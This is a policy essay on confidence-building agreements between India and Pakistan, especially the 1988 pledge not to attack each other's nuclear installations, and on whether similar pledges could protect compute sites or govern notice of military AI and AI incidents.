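# Confidence-building agreements between regional nuclear rivals, and how far they could be adapted to AI

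## What confidence-building measures are, and what India and Pakistan have signed

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step that rival states agree to take so that each is less likely to fear or misread the other. Examples include a telephone line between two army headquarters, a warning before a missile test, and a yearly exchange of information about sensitive sites. Neither state gives up any weapons. India and Pakistan have fought repeatedly since they became independent from Britain in 1947, mostly over Kashmir, a region both claim. Both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Over half a century, they have agreed on a small number of CBMs.

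Relations between India and Pakistan have been poor for most of that time, so their record is a fairly hard test of what rivals will keep doing for each other without trust. It is also a natural place to look for anyone who wants similar promises about artificial intelligence (AI).

### How a CBM differs from arms control

Arms control limits weapons. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. A CBM leaves the arsenals alone and changes what each side knows about the other. The Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024), a policy memo from a Washington think tank, describes nuclear CBMs as actions and policies that promote trust, transparency and stability among nuclear-armed states. It treats them as a complement to formal arms control and no substitute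 for it. (Usage is loose: the same memo later files CBMs under the broad heading of "arms control for stability".)

In practice, a confidence-building measure requires a government to give up less than an arms limit does. A government that announces a missile test a few days ahead can still hold the test, whereas one that accepts a cap loses missiles it wanted. *What's the Future of CBMs in South Asia?* (Dalton, 2016) points out that either side can easily dismiss a measure as selling out national security if it seems to weaken that side's deterrent. According to Dalton, this is why Pakistan's proposal for a "strategic restraint regime" and India's proposal for a pact in which each would promise not to use nuclear weapons first made no progress. The agreements the two countries have signed require smaller concessions than either proposal would have.

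Measures that demand little of either state can still lower the chance of a war that nobody chose, an aim Dalton calls "avoiding inadvertence". *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026), which draws on 30 interviews with Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials, borrows a distinction between deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation from a 2008 RAND Corporation report. Escalation is deliberate when a state knowingly crosses a line to gain an advantage. It is inadvertent when a state does something on purpose, such as holding a military exercise or moving missiles, without foreseeing that its rival will mistake it for preparation for an attack. It is accidental when nobody planned the event, as with a technical failure or a breakdown in command. Threats of retaliation work only on deliberate escalation, because in the other cases nobody decides to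 escalate. Giving the rival information in advance helps prevent inadvertent escalation. To deal with accidents, states need reliable equipment and procedures, and a way to explain quickly what has gone wrong.

A ballistic missile would take a little over six minutes (about 380 seconds) to cover the roughly 700 km between Islamabad and Delhi. This estimate ignores air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, and assumes the most energy-efficient path, which takes √(2R/g) seconds, where R is the distance in metres and g is gravitational acceleration (9.8 m/s²). A missile between Russia and the United States takes about half an hour. In six minutes, officers on the receiving side would have to detect the launch, judge whether it was a test, an accident or an attack, and reach somebody with the authority to respond.

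During a military standoff in 2001–02, India moved three strike corps (its main offensive formations) into Rajasthan, next to Pakistan, and Pakistan tested three types of missile in quick succession. According to the Stimson Center memo, the tests alarmed India and led to a burst of diplomacy in Western capitals. Pakistan presumably wanted India to notice the tests, but a radar operator cannot tell just by looking whether a launch is a signal or the start of an attack. Advance notice at least removes that doubt.

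How well the India–Pakistan measures have worked depends a good deal on what one thinks they are for. Four South Asian scholars reviewed them and reached verdicts ranging from "fairly ineffective" to a "positive role", and Dalton, responding to the four, was struck by how much their expectations differed. The measures have plainly failed to settle the dispute over Kashmir or slow the growth of the arsenals. They have done better at reducing the narrower danger that a test or accident will be misread.

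### The agreements in order

The outline below includes the two 1991 agreements, which concern conventional forces, alongside the nuclear ones.

| Date | Instrument | What the two governments agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the war of December 1971 | Military hotline | A direct line between the two Directors General of Military Operations (DGMOs), the senior operations officers of the two armies |
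| 31 December 1988 | Non-attack agreement | Not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and to exchange lists of them every 1 January |
| 6 April 1991 | Agreement on military exercises | To give advance notice of large exercises and troop movements |
| 6 April 1991 | Agreement on airspace | To keep military aircraft from straying over the border |
| 21 February 1999 | Lahore memorandum | Eight commitments, several of them promises to negotiate further agreements |
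| June 2004 | Foreign secretaries' hotline | A line between the senior career diplomats of the two foreign ministries |
| 3 October 2005 | Missile-test agreement | To give advance notice of ballistic missile flight tests |
| 21 February 2007 | Accident agreement | To tell each other at once about a nuclear-weapons accident that could spread fallout or set off a nuclear war |

India and Pakistan reached three agreements between 1988 and 1991, before either had declared itself a nuclear power, and three more between 2004 and 2007, during regular talks known as the composite dialogue. They have concluded no new nuclear CBM since February 2007.

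None of the nuclear agreements provides for verification, so neither country has a way under them to check that the other has told the truth or kept its promise. The Stimson Center memo calls it ironic that two states with so little trust take each other's word. It also warns that either could stop complying at any time with few consequences, and that neglect could lead them to abandon the agreements. These criticisms are fair, but the memo also quotes the Pakistani scholar Adil Sultan, who thinks it unlikely that either country would accept a verification regime unless its political leaders significantly changed their thinking. If he is right, the alternative to an unverified agreement in 1988 or 2005 was no agreement.

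### The Lahore memorandum, point by point

Most of the later agreements go back to a memorandum signed in Lahore in February 1999, nine months after the nuclear tests. The Indian prime minister, Atal Behari Vajpayee, had travelled there by bus to meet Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif. The two leaders signed a general declaration, in which they promised to intensify their efforts on all disputes, including Kashmir, and to take immediate steps against the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Their foreign secretaries, K. Raghunath and Shamshad Ahmad, signed the more detailed memorandum the same day. NTI's *Lahore Declaration* (1999) and Disarmament Diplomacy's *The Lahore Declaration* (1999) both reproduce the two texts, but a bracketed note in the Disarmament Diplomacy version confuses the Simla Agreement, the 1972 settlement after the previous year's war, with the 1988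 non-attack agreement.

The memorandum has eight points, and its numbering is kept here.

1. *Talks on security concepts and nuclear doctrines.* These lapsed. Officials did hold expert-level meetings on nuclear and conventional CBMs during the composite dialogue and for some years afterwards, but the last round took place in December 2012, and the two sides never reached a written understanding on doctrine.

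2. *Advance notice of ballistic missile flight tests.* The two governments undertook to give notice and also to conclude a formal agreement on it. They did so in 2005. Cruise missiles, which fly low under power through the atmosphere, are absent from both texts, and Dalton observed that the two sides had found it difficult to agree even on that simple addition.

3. *Nuclear accidents.* Each government promised to guard against accidental or unauthorised use of its own weapons. Each also promised to notify the other immediately of any "accidential, unauthorised or unexplained incident" (the spelling is the NTI text's) that could create a risk of fallout or nuclear war, and to try to keep such incidents from being misread. This became the 2007 agreement, signed eight years later to the day. On the Stimson Center memo's summary, the 2007 duty to notify applies to nuclear-weapons accidents, which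 is narrower than the 1999 wording. "Unexplained" covers a case in which the owner of a system does not yet know what it has done or why, and that case matters a good deal for AI.

4. *A halt to nuclear testing.* This remained a unilateral promise. Each country had already announced its own moratorium, and the memorandum records only that both would continue, unless one of them decided that "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests in jeopardy. (The escape clause resembles the withdrawal clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which neither country has joined.) They restated the promise in 2004 and have never turned it into a treaty. Neither has announced a nuclear test since May 1998.

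5. *An agreement on incidents at sea.* The idea was to keep warships and naval aircraft from colliding or provoking one another, as the United States and the Soviet Union had arranged in 1972. India and Pakistan never concluded one. Their coast guards set up a communication link in 2005, which helps with fishermen and search and rescue but leaves the navies out.

6. *Periodic review of existing CBMs.* This lapsed too. The expert meetings did some of the work while they lasted. The Stimson Center memo found that none of the nuclear agreements has a review mechanism of its own, and it regards this as one reason why known gaps stay open.

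7. *Better communication links.* The governments carried this out in part. In 2004 they agreed on the foreign secretaries' hotline and on upgrading the DGMO line. The aim in 1999 was "fail-safe and secure" communication, and in 2024 the Stimson Center memo was still recommending encryption.

8. *Consultation on disarmament and non-proliferation in multilateral forums.* No agreement followed. An exchange in 2012 gives the flavour. Pakistan proposed bilateral arrangements for sharing information on nuclear safety and for early notice of nuclear emergencies, and India replied that multilateral treaties already provided for this.

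Points 2 and 3, the two that grew into full agreements, each name an event, a test or an accident, and say who must tell whom about it. An official can comply by sending one message, and the other side will notice if it does not come. Most of the commitments that lapsed called for continuing talks, which a government can let drop for years without an identifiable breach. The testing moratorium survived for a different reason, since each government can keep it by not testing. Eight commitments are a small sample, and the incidents-at-sea promise did not become a full agreement even though it was just as concrete as the missile one. Still, a new measure would probably do better to set a specific duty than to state an intention to consult.

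### Kargil

The memorandum set a deadline of mid-1999 for experts to work out the technical details, but by then the two countries were at war.

During the previous winter, Pakistani troops had crossed the Line of Control, the military line that divides Indian-held from Pakistani-held Kashmir, and occupied heights near the town of Kargil, overlooking the road that supplies India's forces in Ladakh. Indian patrols found them in early May, about ten weeks after the signing. India fought to retake the positions with infantry, artillery and air strikes, but kept its aircraft on its own side of the line. On 4 July Sharif met President Bill Clinton in Washington and agreed to withdraw, and the fighting ended later that month. India says more than 500 of its soldiers died. Pakistan's losses are still disputed.

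The Stimson Center memo concludes that Kargil and the standoff of 2001–02 highlighted the weakness of the Lahore memorandum and prolonged the stalemate over CBMs. The second claim is easier to accept than the first. Kargil was deliberate escalation in McClafferty's sense. Pakistani commanders had not misread an Indian exercise, and even perfect compliance with a duty to announce missile tests would not have stopped them. Kargil damaged everything that depended on goodwill. Indian leaders had reason to feel that Pakistan had used the summit as cover, and the two sides took five years to return to the agenda. They then agreed on three nuclear CBMs in four years, all of which took up points from the 1999 memorandum.

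### May 2025 and where relations stand

The most recent fighting began with a terrorist attack on 22 April 2025, when gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any part in it. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist infrastructure, two of them deep in Pakistani Punjab. Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft in response. It has since claimed eight, while the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), an early reconstruction of the conflict, found evidence for up to four. Both sides then launched drone attacks, the first time they had used drones to do serious damage to each other. On the night of 9–10 May Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles and India hit Pakistani air bases. After urgent American diplomacy, the two sides agreed a ceasefire over the DGMO hotline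 on 10 May, although India insists that it was a bilateral arrangement. At least 70 people died, according to The New Indian Express' *Pakistan minister in India to attend regional meeting* (2026).

Analysts rank the episode differently. McClafferty described it as the most severe military confrontation between the two countries since 1971, while Kimball and Liang (2025), in *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, called it the worst direct violence since Kargil. The 2025 strikes reached much further into each country than the fighting at Kargil, which killed far more soldiers.

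Most of the escalation was again deliberate, and the CBMs did not prevent it. Some of McClafferty's interviewees still thought two of them helped contain it: the hotline, which the militaries used throughout, and the promise not to attack nuclear sites, which both sides kept. The two sides also misread each other a good deal in areas that no agreement covers. According to the Stimson Center reconstruction, Pakistan publicly denied having sent drones into India on the night of 7–8 May. When India struck air defences in Pakistan the next morning and presented this as a measured reply, the Pakistani public saw fresh aggression. Both navies were also manoeuvring in the western Indian Ocean, still without the incidents-at-sea agreement that their governments had promised at Lahore.

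Relations have barely improved since. Pakistan's airspace ban on Indian aircraft now runs until 24 December 2026, twenty months after it was first imposed, according to Geo News' *Pakistan extends airspace closure for Indian aircraft by another month* (2026). Formal trade remains suspended, though *India-Pakistan Trade* (Pramanick, 2026) reported that Pakistani payments for Indian goods had risen, with some trade continuing in medicines and through third countries. India has also suspended its part in the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which divides the rivers the two countries share. In June its foreign ministry repeated that the treaty would stay suspended until Pakistan stopped cross-border terrorism, according to IANS's *Indus Water Treaty remains in abeyance over Pakistan's support for cross-border terrorism* (2026). In August the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told parliament that normal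 relations as a whole depended on much the same condition, according to *India-Pakistan Ties Can Move Ahead Only After End to Cross-Border Terror* (Manhotra, 2026). Nirupama Rao, a former head of the Indian foreign service, wrote in The Straits Times' *India-Pakistan ties* (2026) that the relationship was "perhaps colder than at almost any point since 1947".

India and Pakistan still have some contact. Singh (2026), in *What's Driving India-Pakistan's Track-II Talks After Operation Sindoor*, described the quiet reopening of a Track II channel (unofficial talks between people outside government). An open letter by 117 prominent Indians and Pakistanis set off an acrimonious debate in India about whether to resume official dialogue (Global Southasia, *Beneath the rhetoric, India and Pakistan find room for cooperation*, 2026). On 20 November Pakistan's climate minister, Musadik Malik, arrived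 in New Delhi, the first Pakistani minister to visit since the conflict. The trip is weak evidence of better relations, because Malik came for a cultural forum of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose rules oblige the host to invite every member, and India had addressed its invitation to a different minister (Rana, *Culture comes to the security club*, 2026).

India and Pakistan no longer have an official forum for discussing their CBMs. The expert talks that produced and maintained the agreements have not met since 2012, so officials have no regular meeting at which to fix gaps in the existing texts, let alone raise a new subject such as AI.

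### What this leaves open for AI

No AI agreement between regional rivals is publicly known. Whether older confidence-building measures could serve as models remains an open question. It has three parts, which correspond to the main promises India and Pakistan have made to each other.

- Could rivals promise not to attack each other's compute sites, meaning data centres, or clusters of them, large enough to train or run advanced AI systems?
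- Could they give notice before deploying or exercising with military AI, the systems that armed forces use for sensing, planning, targeting, cyber operations or control of weapons?
- Could they tell each other about AI incidents, in which a system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour causes harm or could pass for a hostile act, soon enough to prevent a wrong response?

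## The promise not to attack listed nuclear sites

The 1988 promise not to attack nuclear installations is the oldest nuclear agreement between India and Pakistan, and the one they have kept most regularly. They made it because Pakistan feared that India would copy an Israeli air raid on Iraq, and India came to fear how Pakistan would retaliate.

### From Osirak to Islamabad

In June 1981 Israeli jets bombed Osirak, an unfinished research reactor near Baghdad, to stop Iraq from using it to make a bomb. Pakistan was then developing a uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad, that could produce material for nuclear weapons. *Through the Sands of Time*, a Stanley Center paper by Pakistani scholar Rabia Akhtar and Indian scholar Ruhee Neog, traces Pakistan's interest in a non-attack agreement to the raid.

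*Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) is the fullest history of the agreement and draws on declassified documents and interviews. Between 1982 and 1985, Pakistan received intelligence from several sources that India might bomb its enrichment facilities, either alone or with Israel or the Soviet forces in Afghanistan. At a 1983 meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist, Munir Ahmad Khan, warned his Indian counterpart, Raja Ramanna, that Pakistan would answer a strike on the installations around Islamabad by attacking the nuclear facilities in Mumbai. In 1984, after a report of a joint Indian and Israeli plan to attack Kahuta, Pakistan displayed its new American F-16 fighters. These gave India reason to worry as well, since they could reach its reactors.

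By the mid-1980s each side had something to lose, so a reciprocal promise made sense. India's prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, and Pakistan's military ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, announced one at a joint press conference in New Delhi on 17 December 1985. India's foreign minister told parliament that the aim was to reassure Pakistan.

Officials turned the announcement into a treaty over three rounds of talks between 1986 and 1988, settling most of the text in the first two. The main obstacle was a Pakistani proposal for a clause on regular contacts to check that the agreement was working. India thought the clause redundant, because the two sides would be exchanging lists anyway, and suspected that Pakistan would use it to introduce mutual inspections, which it had long promoted. Pakistan's negotiators denied this but gave way in June 1988. A huge Indian army exercise called Brasstacks, in the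 winter of 1986–87, had revived Pakistani fears of an attack, which may have added some urgency. Zia died in an air crash in August 1988. The two foreign secretaries signed the agreement on 31 December, during a summit in Islamabad between Gandhi and Pakistan's new prime minister, Benazir Bhutto.

The United States had encouraged the talks, hoping they would also lead to a deal under which neither country would make, test or transfer nuclear weapons, according to a National Security Council paper from the autumn of 1986 that Mehmood quotes. Some scholars think India's motive was nearly the opposite, and that it accepted Pakistan's programme to justify its own. Mehmood rejects this and takes Indian ministers at their word that they wanted a first step towards better relations. The two explanations are compatible, and P. V. Narasimha Rao, India's foreign minister in early 1989, was careful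 to tell parliament that "the options are as open as before".

### What the text forbids

The agreement has three articles and fits on two pages. Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988) reproduces it in full.

Article I bars each country from "undertaking, encouraging or participating in, directly or indirectly, any action" aimed at destroying or damaging a nuclear installation or facility in the other. The words "encouraging" and "indirectly" extend the ban to attacks carried out through an ally or a militant group, which matters given Pakistan's earlier fears about Israel. "Any action" is wider than "armed attack", and on an ordinary reading it would include sabotage or a computer virus meant to wreck centrifuges. India and Pakistan have never confirmed that reading, and Mehmood recommends that they either do so or sign a separate ban on disruptive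 cyberattacks. Spying on a site is allowed if it is not meant to lead to damage.

Under the same article, the protected sites include power and research reactors, and plants for fuel fabrication, uranium enrichment, isotope separation and reprocessing (the chemical recovery of plutonium and uranium from spent fuel). They also include "any other installations with fresh or irradiated nuclear fuel and materials in any form" and places that store significant quantities of radioactive material. Civilian and military sites have the same protection.

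Article II requires each country to give the other the latitude and longitude of its nuclear installations and facilities on 1 January of each year, "and whenever there is any change". Article III makes the agreement subject to ratification. The agreement has no exception for wartime and no procedure for settling disputes.

Sources disagree about when the agreement took effect. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) gives 27 January 1991, as does News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026), from India's state broadcaster. NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* gives 1 January 1991, and a note under the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' copy of the agreement gives December 1990. The governments' date is almost certainly right. According to NTI's *India Nuclear Chronology* (2011), the foreign secretaries met in December 1990 and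 agreed to exchange the ratification documents the following month, which probably explains the earlier dates. The two countries first exchanged lists on 1 January 1992.

The closest thing to a worldwide rule is Article 56 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of international wars. *Mitigating the Threat of Attacks on Nuclear Facilities* (Mayhew, 2025) sets out its terms, which differ from those of the 1988 agreement in several ways.

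| | Additional Protocol I, Article 56 | India–Pakistan agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear sites protected | Power stations only | Reactors, fuel-cycle plants and other places that hold nuclear material |
| Other sites protected | Dams and dykes | None |
| When the ban applies | If an attack may release "dangerous forces" and so cause severe civilian losses | Always |
| Exception | A power station in regular, significant and direct support of military operations, if an attack is the only feasible way to end that support | None |
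| Military targets nearby | Protected if an attack on them carries the same danger | No provision |
| How the enemy knows where the sites are | Optional marking with three orange circles | Yearly lists of coordinates |

The exception for power stations is narrower than it looks because, according to a Red Cross commentary that Mayhew cites, an army can usually cut the power lines and leave the reactor alone. A bigger difficulty is that neither India nor Pakistan is a party to the protocol. Customary law still binds them, but it requires particular care around such installations and doesn't ban attacks on them outright. Article 56 doesn't cover enrichment plants at all, including Kahuta, the original source of the trouble.

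Article 56 also encourages states to make further agreements to protect such sites. Mayhew counts the India–Pakistan agreement as the only bilateral treaty on the subject.

### The exchange of 1 January 2026

The most recent exchange, the 35th in a row, took place less than eight months after the fighting of May 2025. In Islamabad, foreign ministry officials handed Pakistan's list to a representative of the Indian High Commission. At the same time, in New Delhi, India's Ministry of External Affairs handed its list to a representative of the Pakistan High Commission.

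The two governments time the exchange carefully. In 2019 Pakistan handed over its list at 10:00 and India at 10:30, according to the Pakistan High Commission in New Delhi's *Annual Exchange of Nuclear Installations and Facilities List between Pakistan and India* (2019). Indian time is half an hour ahead, so the handovers were simultaneous and neither country had to go first.

Each government then announced that the exchange had happened, without releasing the lists. They also swapped lists of the prisoners they hold from each other's countries, as Rediff's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* (2026) reported. The procedure needs only a few diplomats, and ministers don't have to meet. This must be part of the reason it has survived periods when nearly all other contact stopped. The two sides exchanged lists in January 2002, while their armies were mobilised along the border,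 and again in January 2009, a few weeks after the Mumbai attacks, which Dawn reported had derailed five years of peace talks. The next exchange is due on 1 January 2027.

### What the lists leave out

Only the 1999 lists are public, in an Indian collection of diplomatic documents. Mehmood found that both countries' lists gave coordinates in degrees and minutes, without seconds.

A minute of latitude is about 1.85 km, so rounding the coordinates to the nearest minute can move a point by nearly a kilometre. Mehmood adds another 2 to 5 km, reasoning that the coordinates mark the middle of a protected area, which may not be where the plant is. The site could then be anywhere within 3 to 6 km of the stated point. A circle with a 6 km radius covers about 113 km², the size of a fair-sized city. For some sensitive sites, the two countries gave the coordinates of a nearby town. None of this clearly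 breaks Article II, which does not specify how precise the coordinates must be.

The vagueness of the coordinates answers one objection to the agreement, that an attacker could use the lists to plan a surprise first strike. It also weakens one of the benefits Mehmood claims. Mehmood says both armed forces presumably load the coordinates into their missiles, artillery and aircraft as places not to hit, which would help prevent accidents. But coordinates too vague for targeting don't show precisely what to avoid either. A military could avoid the whole area around each site, but an area that large may well contain an air base or barracks that it would want to attack in a war. There is no public evidence of what either side does with the lists.

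The lists may be incomplete. In January 1992, a week after the first exchange, a news agency quoted unnamed Pakistani sources who complained that India had left out important sites. NTI records that each side has questioned the other's list. According to Mehmood, neither government has made the accusation officially. Mehmood also argues that an incomplete list would not violate the agreement, because Article II lets each country choose which sites to declare.

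India and Pakistan probably do act as though each may choose which nuclear sites to list, but it is doubtful that the treaty allows this. Article II refers to each country's "nuclear installations and facilities", which Article I defines broadly, and it has no wording that lets a government choose among them. Pakistan's statement in January 2026 described the duty as covering installations and facilities "falling within its definition". If the definition determines what must be listed, leaving out an enrichment plant is a breach. Both governments seem content not to press the point, presumably because each has sites it would rather not declare.

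Article I bans attacks on "any" nuclear installation or facility in the other country, whether or not that country has declared it. Mehmood nonetheless counts the status of undeclared sites among the questions that the two governments have never settled, and a commander can hardly avoid a plant he does not know about.

The agreement gives neither side a way to check the other's list. The Stanley Center paper suggests that the yearly exchange "does allow for a certain kind of verification", but the exchange confirms only that a list has arrived. A modest clause on regular contacts, which could have given officials a place to raise doubts, was dropped in 1988. Mehmood would like to restore something similar through a standing commission that reviews how the agreement is working. The commission would be set up separately, because reopening the text could put the whole agreement at risk.

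### Weapon stores and accidental strikes

Neither India nor Pakistan admitted to having nuclear weapons in 1988, and the agreement does not mention them. A depot holding warheads would still seem to qualify for protection, because warheads contain plutonium or highly enriched uranium and the definition covers installations with nuclear "materials in any form". Some analysts also think the negotiators wrote "installation or facility" so that "installation" would cover military sites without naming them.

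Neither country is at all likely to declare its weapon depots. Both rely on hiding their weapons from the other, and Mehmood thinks the freedom to leave such places off the list is one reason they find the agreement acceptable. The agreement therefore probably gives the depots legal protection even though they are not listed. A missile base without warheads has no nuclear material, so it probably falls outside the definition. A mobile launcher carrying a warhead does have nuclear material, but it is a stretch to call a truck an installation. It is also unclear whether the agreement protects reactors still under construction, which is an awkward uncertainty because Osirak was unfinished when Israel bombed it.

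The words "aimed at" are also a problem because they make the ban depend on the attacker's intent. If a missile meant for a barracks goes off course and hits a reactor, the plain wording has not been breached, because the action was not aimed at damaging the reactor. The same is probably true of a deliberate attack on an air base next to a nuclear plant, even if the attacker could foresee damage to the plant. Pakistan or India might argue that "indirectly" covers such a case, but the word more naturally describes how a party takes part in an attack, and the action would still have to be aimed at a nuclear site. Article 56 is stronger here because it protects military targets near a power station whenever hitting them could release radiation.

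Both uncertainties apply to the drone that struck Pakistan's Kirana Hills in May 2025. The area has long been associated with Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. Whether the strike was a breach depends on what is stored there and what the operator was aiming at, and an outsider cannot easily establish either.

### Whether the pledge has restrained anyone

Neither country has carried out a military attack on the other's nuclear sites since 1988. Mehmood and the Stanley Center paper both describe this as a success for the agreement. But the two countries may never have wanted to bomb each other's reactors, in which case the pledge didn't prevent any attacks.

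To tell these explanations apart, it would help to have evidence that a leader or commander seriously considered such a strike and dropped it because of the agreement. No such evidence is public. Mehmood found no confirmed instance of either side even discussing an attack on nuclear sites since the signing, but acknowledged that war plans are too secret for this to prove much. The remaining option is to look at each crisis and ask whether the pledge could have made a difference.

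The agreement almost certainly made no difference in the Kargil war of 1999, because India's decision to keep its aircraft on its own side of the Line of Control restricted it much more than the agreement did. In the standoff of 2001–02, neither side launched a major attack. In February 2019, India bombed what it described as a militant camp near Balakot, and Pakistan responded the next day with an air operation close to the Line of Control. Threats of missile attacks followed, but both governments were choosing targets that would let them stop fighting, and a nuclear plant would have been about the worst choice.

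The May 2025 conflict is a better test, because missiles and drones reached air bases deep inside both countries. Some of McClafferty's interviewees gave the pledge some credit, and they may be right. Several of them knew more about the decisions first-hand than any outside analyst. But both governments had good reason to spare nuclear sites even without a treaty. Hitting a working reactor could have spread radiation across the region, including the attacker's own territory. It would also have invited retaliation, and might have looked like the start of an attempt to destroy the other side's nuclear forces.

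India also refrained from attacking before the 1988 treaty, even though rumours of an Indian strike circulated from 1982 onwards and Brasstacks brought a serious military crisis. In one account that Mehmood reports, India doubted that it could destroy Pakistan's nuclear complex without retaliation and radioactive contamination around Islamabad and Bombay. Munir Ahmad Khan's warning in Vienna may therefore have already deterred the kind of attack that the treaty later prohibited.

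Experience in the Middle East is consistent with this. The reactors that Iran, Iraq, Israel and the United States attacked between 1980 and 2007 were not operating, so the attackers ran little risk of causing a radioactive release. India and Pakistan have working reactors, and each can hit the other's. The 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites show that a government will still attack such sites if it thinks the gain is worth the risk.

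This evidence gives little reason to think the pledge restrained anyone in 1999, 2001–02 or 2019. It may have done so in 2025, but that is unproven.

A promise not to attack can be useful if it makes the other country worry less, even if the country that made it never meant to attack. The agreement between India and Pakistan has a mixed record on this. In the early hours of 28 May 1998, just before its first nuclear tests, Pakistan summoned the Indian High Commissioner to warn against an attack on its nuclear sites, citing intelligence about a joint Indian and Israeli raid. By then the two countries had exchanged lists seven times. The pledge had not, as Mehmood puts it elsewhere, laid such fears to rest. But it did give India something specific to cite when its foreign ministry replied that India stood by its agreements. Israel sent reassurances through American and UN channels, and the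 United States concluded that an attack was unlikely. It is unclear how much weight Pakistan gave to India's reply.

Mehmood makes several stronger claims for the agreement, including that it let both countries spend less on the air defences they had kept on high alert around nuclear sites before 1988. Mehmood also claims that commanders can no longer treat those sites as ordinary targets and would have to ask the political leadership before attacking one, which slows decisions in a crisis. Both effects are plausible, but Mehmood infers them mostly from the existence of the agreement and does not cite budgets or orders that would confirm them.

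The diplomatic benefits are easier to document. President Reagan wrote to both prime ministers to praise the agreement, and Mehmood credits it with helping them avoid American sanctions and keep American aid through 1989. An agreement to re-establish the military hotline followed in 1990, and the two conventional agreements followed in April 1991, but a crisis over Kashmir in 1990 gave the governments a more pressing reason to want all three.

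Dalton has dismissed the agreement as largely symbolic because satellite images now show where most nuclear sites are. This is a fair criticism of the lists as a source of information, and their vagueness strengthens it. But the exchange also obliges both foreign ministries to renew their promise every 1 January, whatever else is going on, and satellite images can't replace that. If one ministry sent no list that day, the other would know immediately that something had changed. This early warning takes almost no effort to maintain, and it may be the most useful thing the agreement now provides.

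### India's offers to widen the pledge

India first tried to extend the promise to cities and economic targets in January 1994, in one of six informal papers it sent to Pakistan.

Pakistan had two objections. First, a promise not to aim nuclear weapons at cities would have implied that both countries had them and might be allowed to keep them. Neither had yet declared itself a nuclear power, and Pakistan was campaigning for a region free of nuclear weapons. Second, Pakistan thought the offer one-sided. Many of its cities, factories and main roads lie close to the Indian border, and India's conventional forces are much larger, so a written promise would do little for those places if an Indian army could still reach them. In February Pakistan replied that India should show its good intentions by pulling back troops concentrated opposite major population centres and withdrawing long-range artillery,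 missiles and deep-strike aircraft, but India was not interested.

India made the offer again in October 1998. The nuclear tests that May had largely removed the first objection, but Pakistan still refused. According to Mehmood, its negotiators saw the humanitarian value of the idea but would not accept it without some protection against India's conventional forces. Pakistan relies on its nuclear weapons to deter an invasion by a stronger neighbour, and the threat to cities is part of that deterrent. The 1988 agreement left that threat and both arsenals in place while protecting sites that both countries were anxious about. Under the wider pledge, Pakistan would have given up much more than India.

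Dalton proposed two smaller additions: covering large dams, which Article 56 already protects, and sharing information about terrorist threats to listed sites. The Stanley Center paper expresses caution about any expansion and attributes the agreement's survival to its narrow scope.

India's offer of a wider pledge became harder to reconcile with its own position in 1999, when it published a draft nuclear doctrine that relied on threatening an attacker with unacceptable damage. India would probably find it hard to inflict damage on that scale while sparing cities and industry. NTI judged that the doctrine had made a wider pledge less likely.

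## Whether a non-attack promise could cover compute sites

India and Pakistan negotiated their non-attack promise after Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor gave Pakistan reason to fear a similar attack. No comparable attack on data centres had occurred until March 2026, when Iranian drones hit Amazon's in the Gulf. Those strikes, and the later ones on Tehran, help show why rivals might want a promise to protect compute sites and why they might refuse to make one.

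### The strikes on the Gulf and Tehran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran responded with hundreds of drones and missiles, some of them aimed at neighbouring states that host American bases. Before sunrise on 1 March, Shahed drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) owned by Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). A drone strike near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, damaged it. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Iran's Fars News Agency described the Bahrain site as a deliberate target. Just Security's legal analysis, *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, found it unclear whether the drone narrowly missed the data centre or was meant for something else nearby.

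AWS groups its data centres into "availability zones", which are far enough apart that one fire or flood should not stop them all. The strikes impaired two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026). They caused structural damage, the buildings lost power, and water from the fire suppression ruined more equipment. With several zones down at once, the usual backup arrangements failed. Three large Emirati banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing firm Careem reported outages.

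Georgia Tech cites a Financial Times report that another drone struck an Amazon data centre in Bahrain on 1 April. Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center* (2026) reports that missiles hit the headquarters of Batelco, a Bahraini telecoms company that hosts AWS equipment, on the same day. This may well be the same attack. AWS's whole Bahrain region went offline that month. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three Emirati zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups or whatever data they could still reach.

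Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) claimed responsibility for the March attacks and told state media that it aimed to identify these centres' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Iranian media also pointed to the American military's use of Anthropic's AI model Claude, which runs on AWS. Iran said it had targeted Microsoft facilities too, but Microsoft denied any hits or outages. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the sites did any military work. It suggests that Iran instead wanted to raise the cost of the war for America's Gulf partners, frighten off investors and disrupt daily life.

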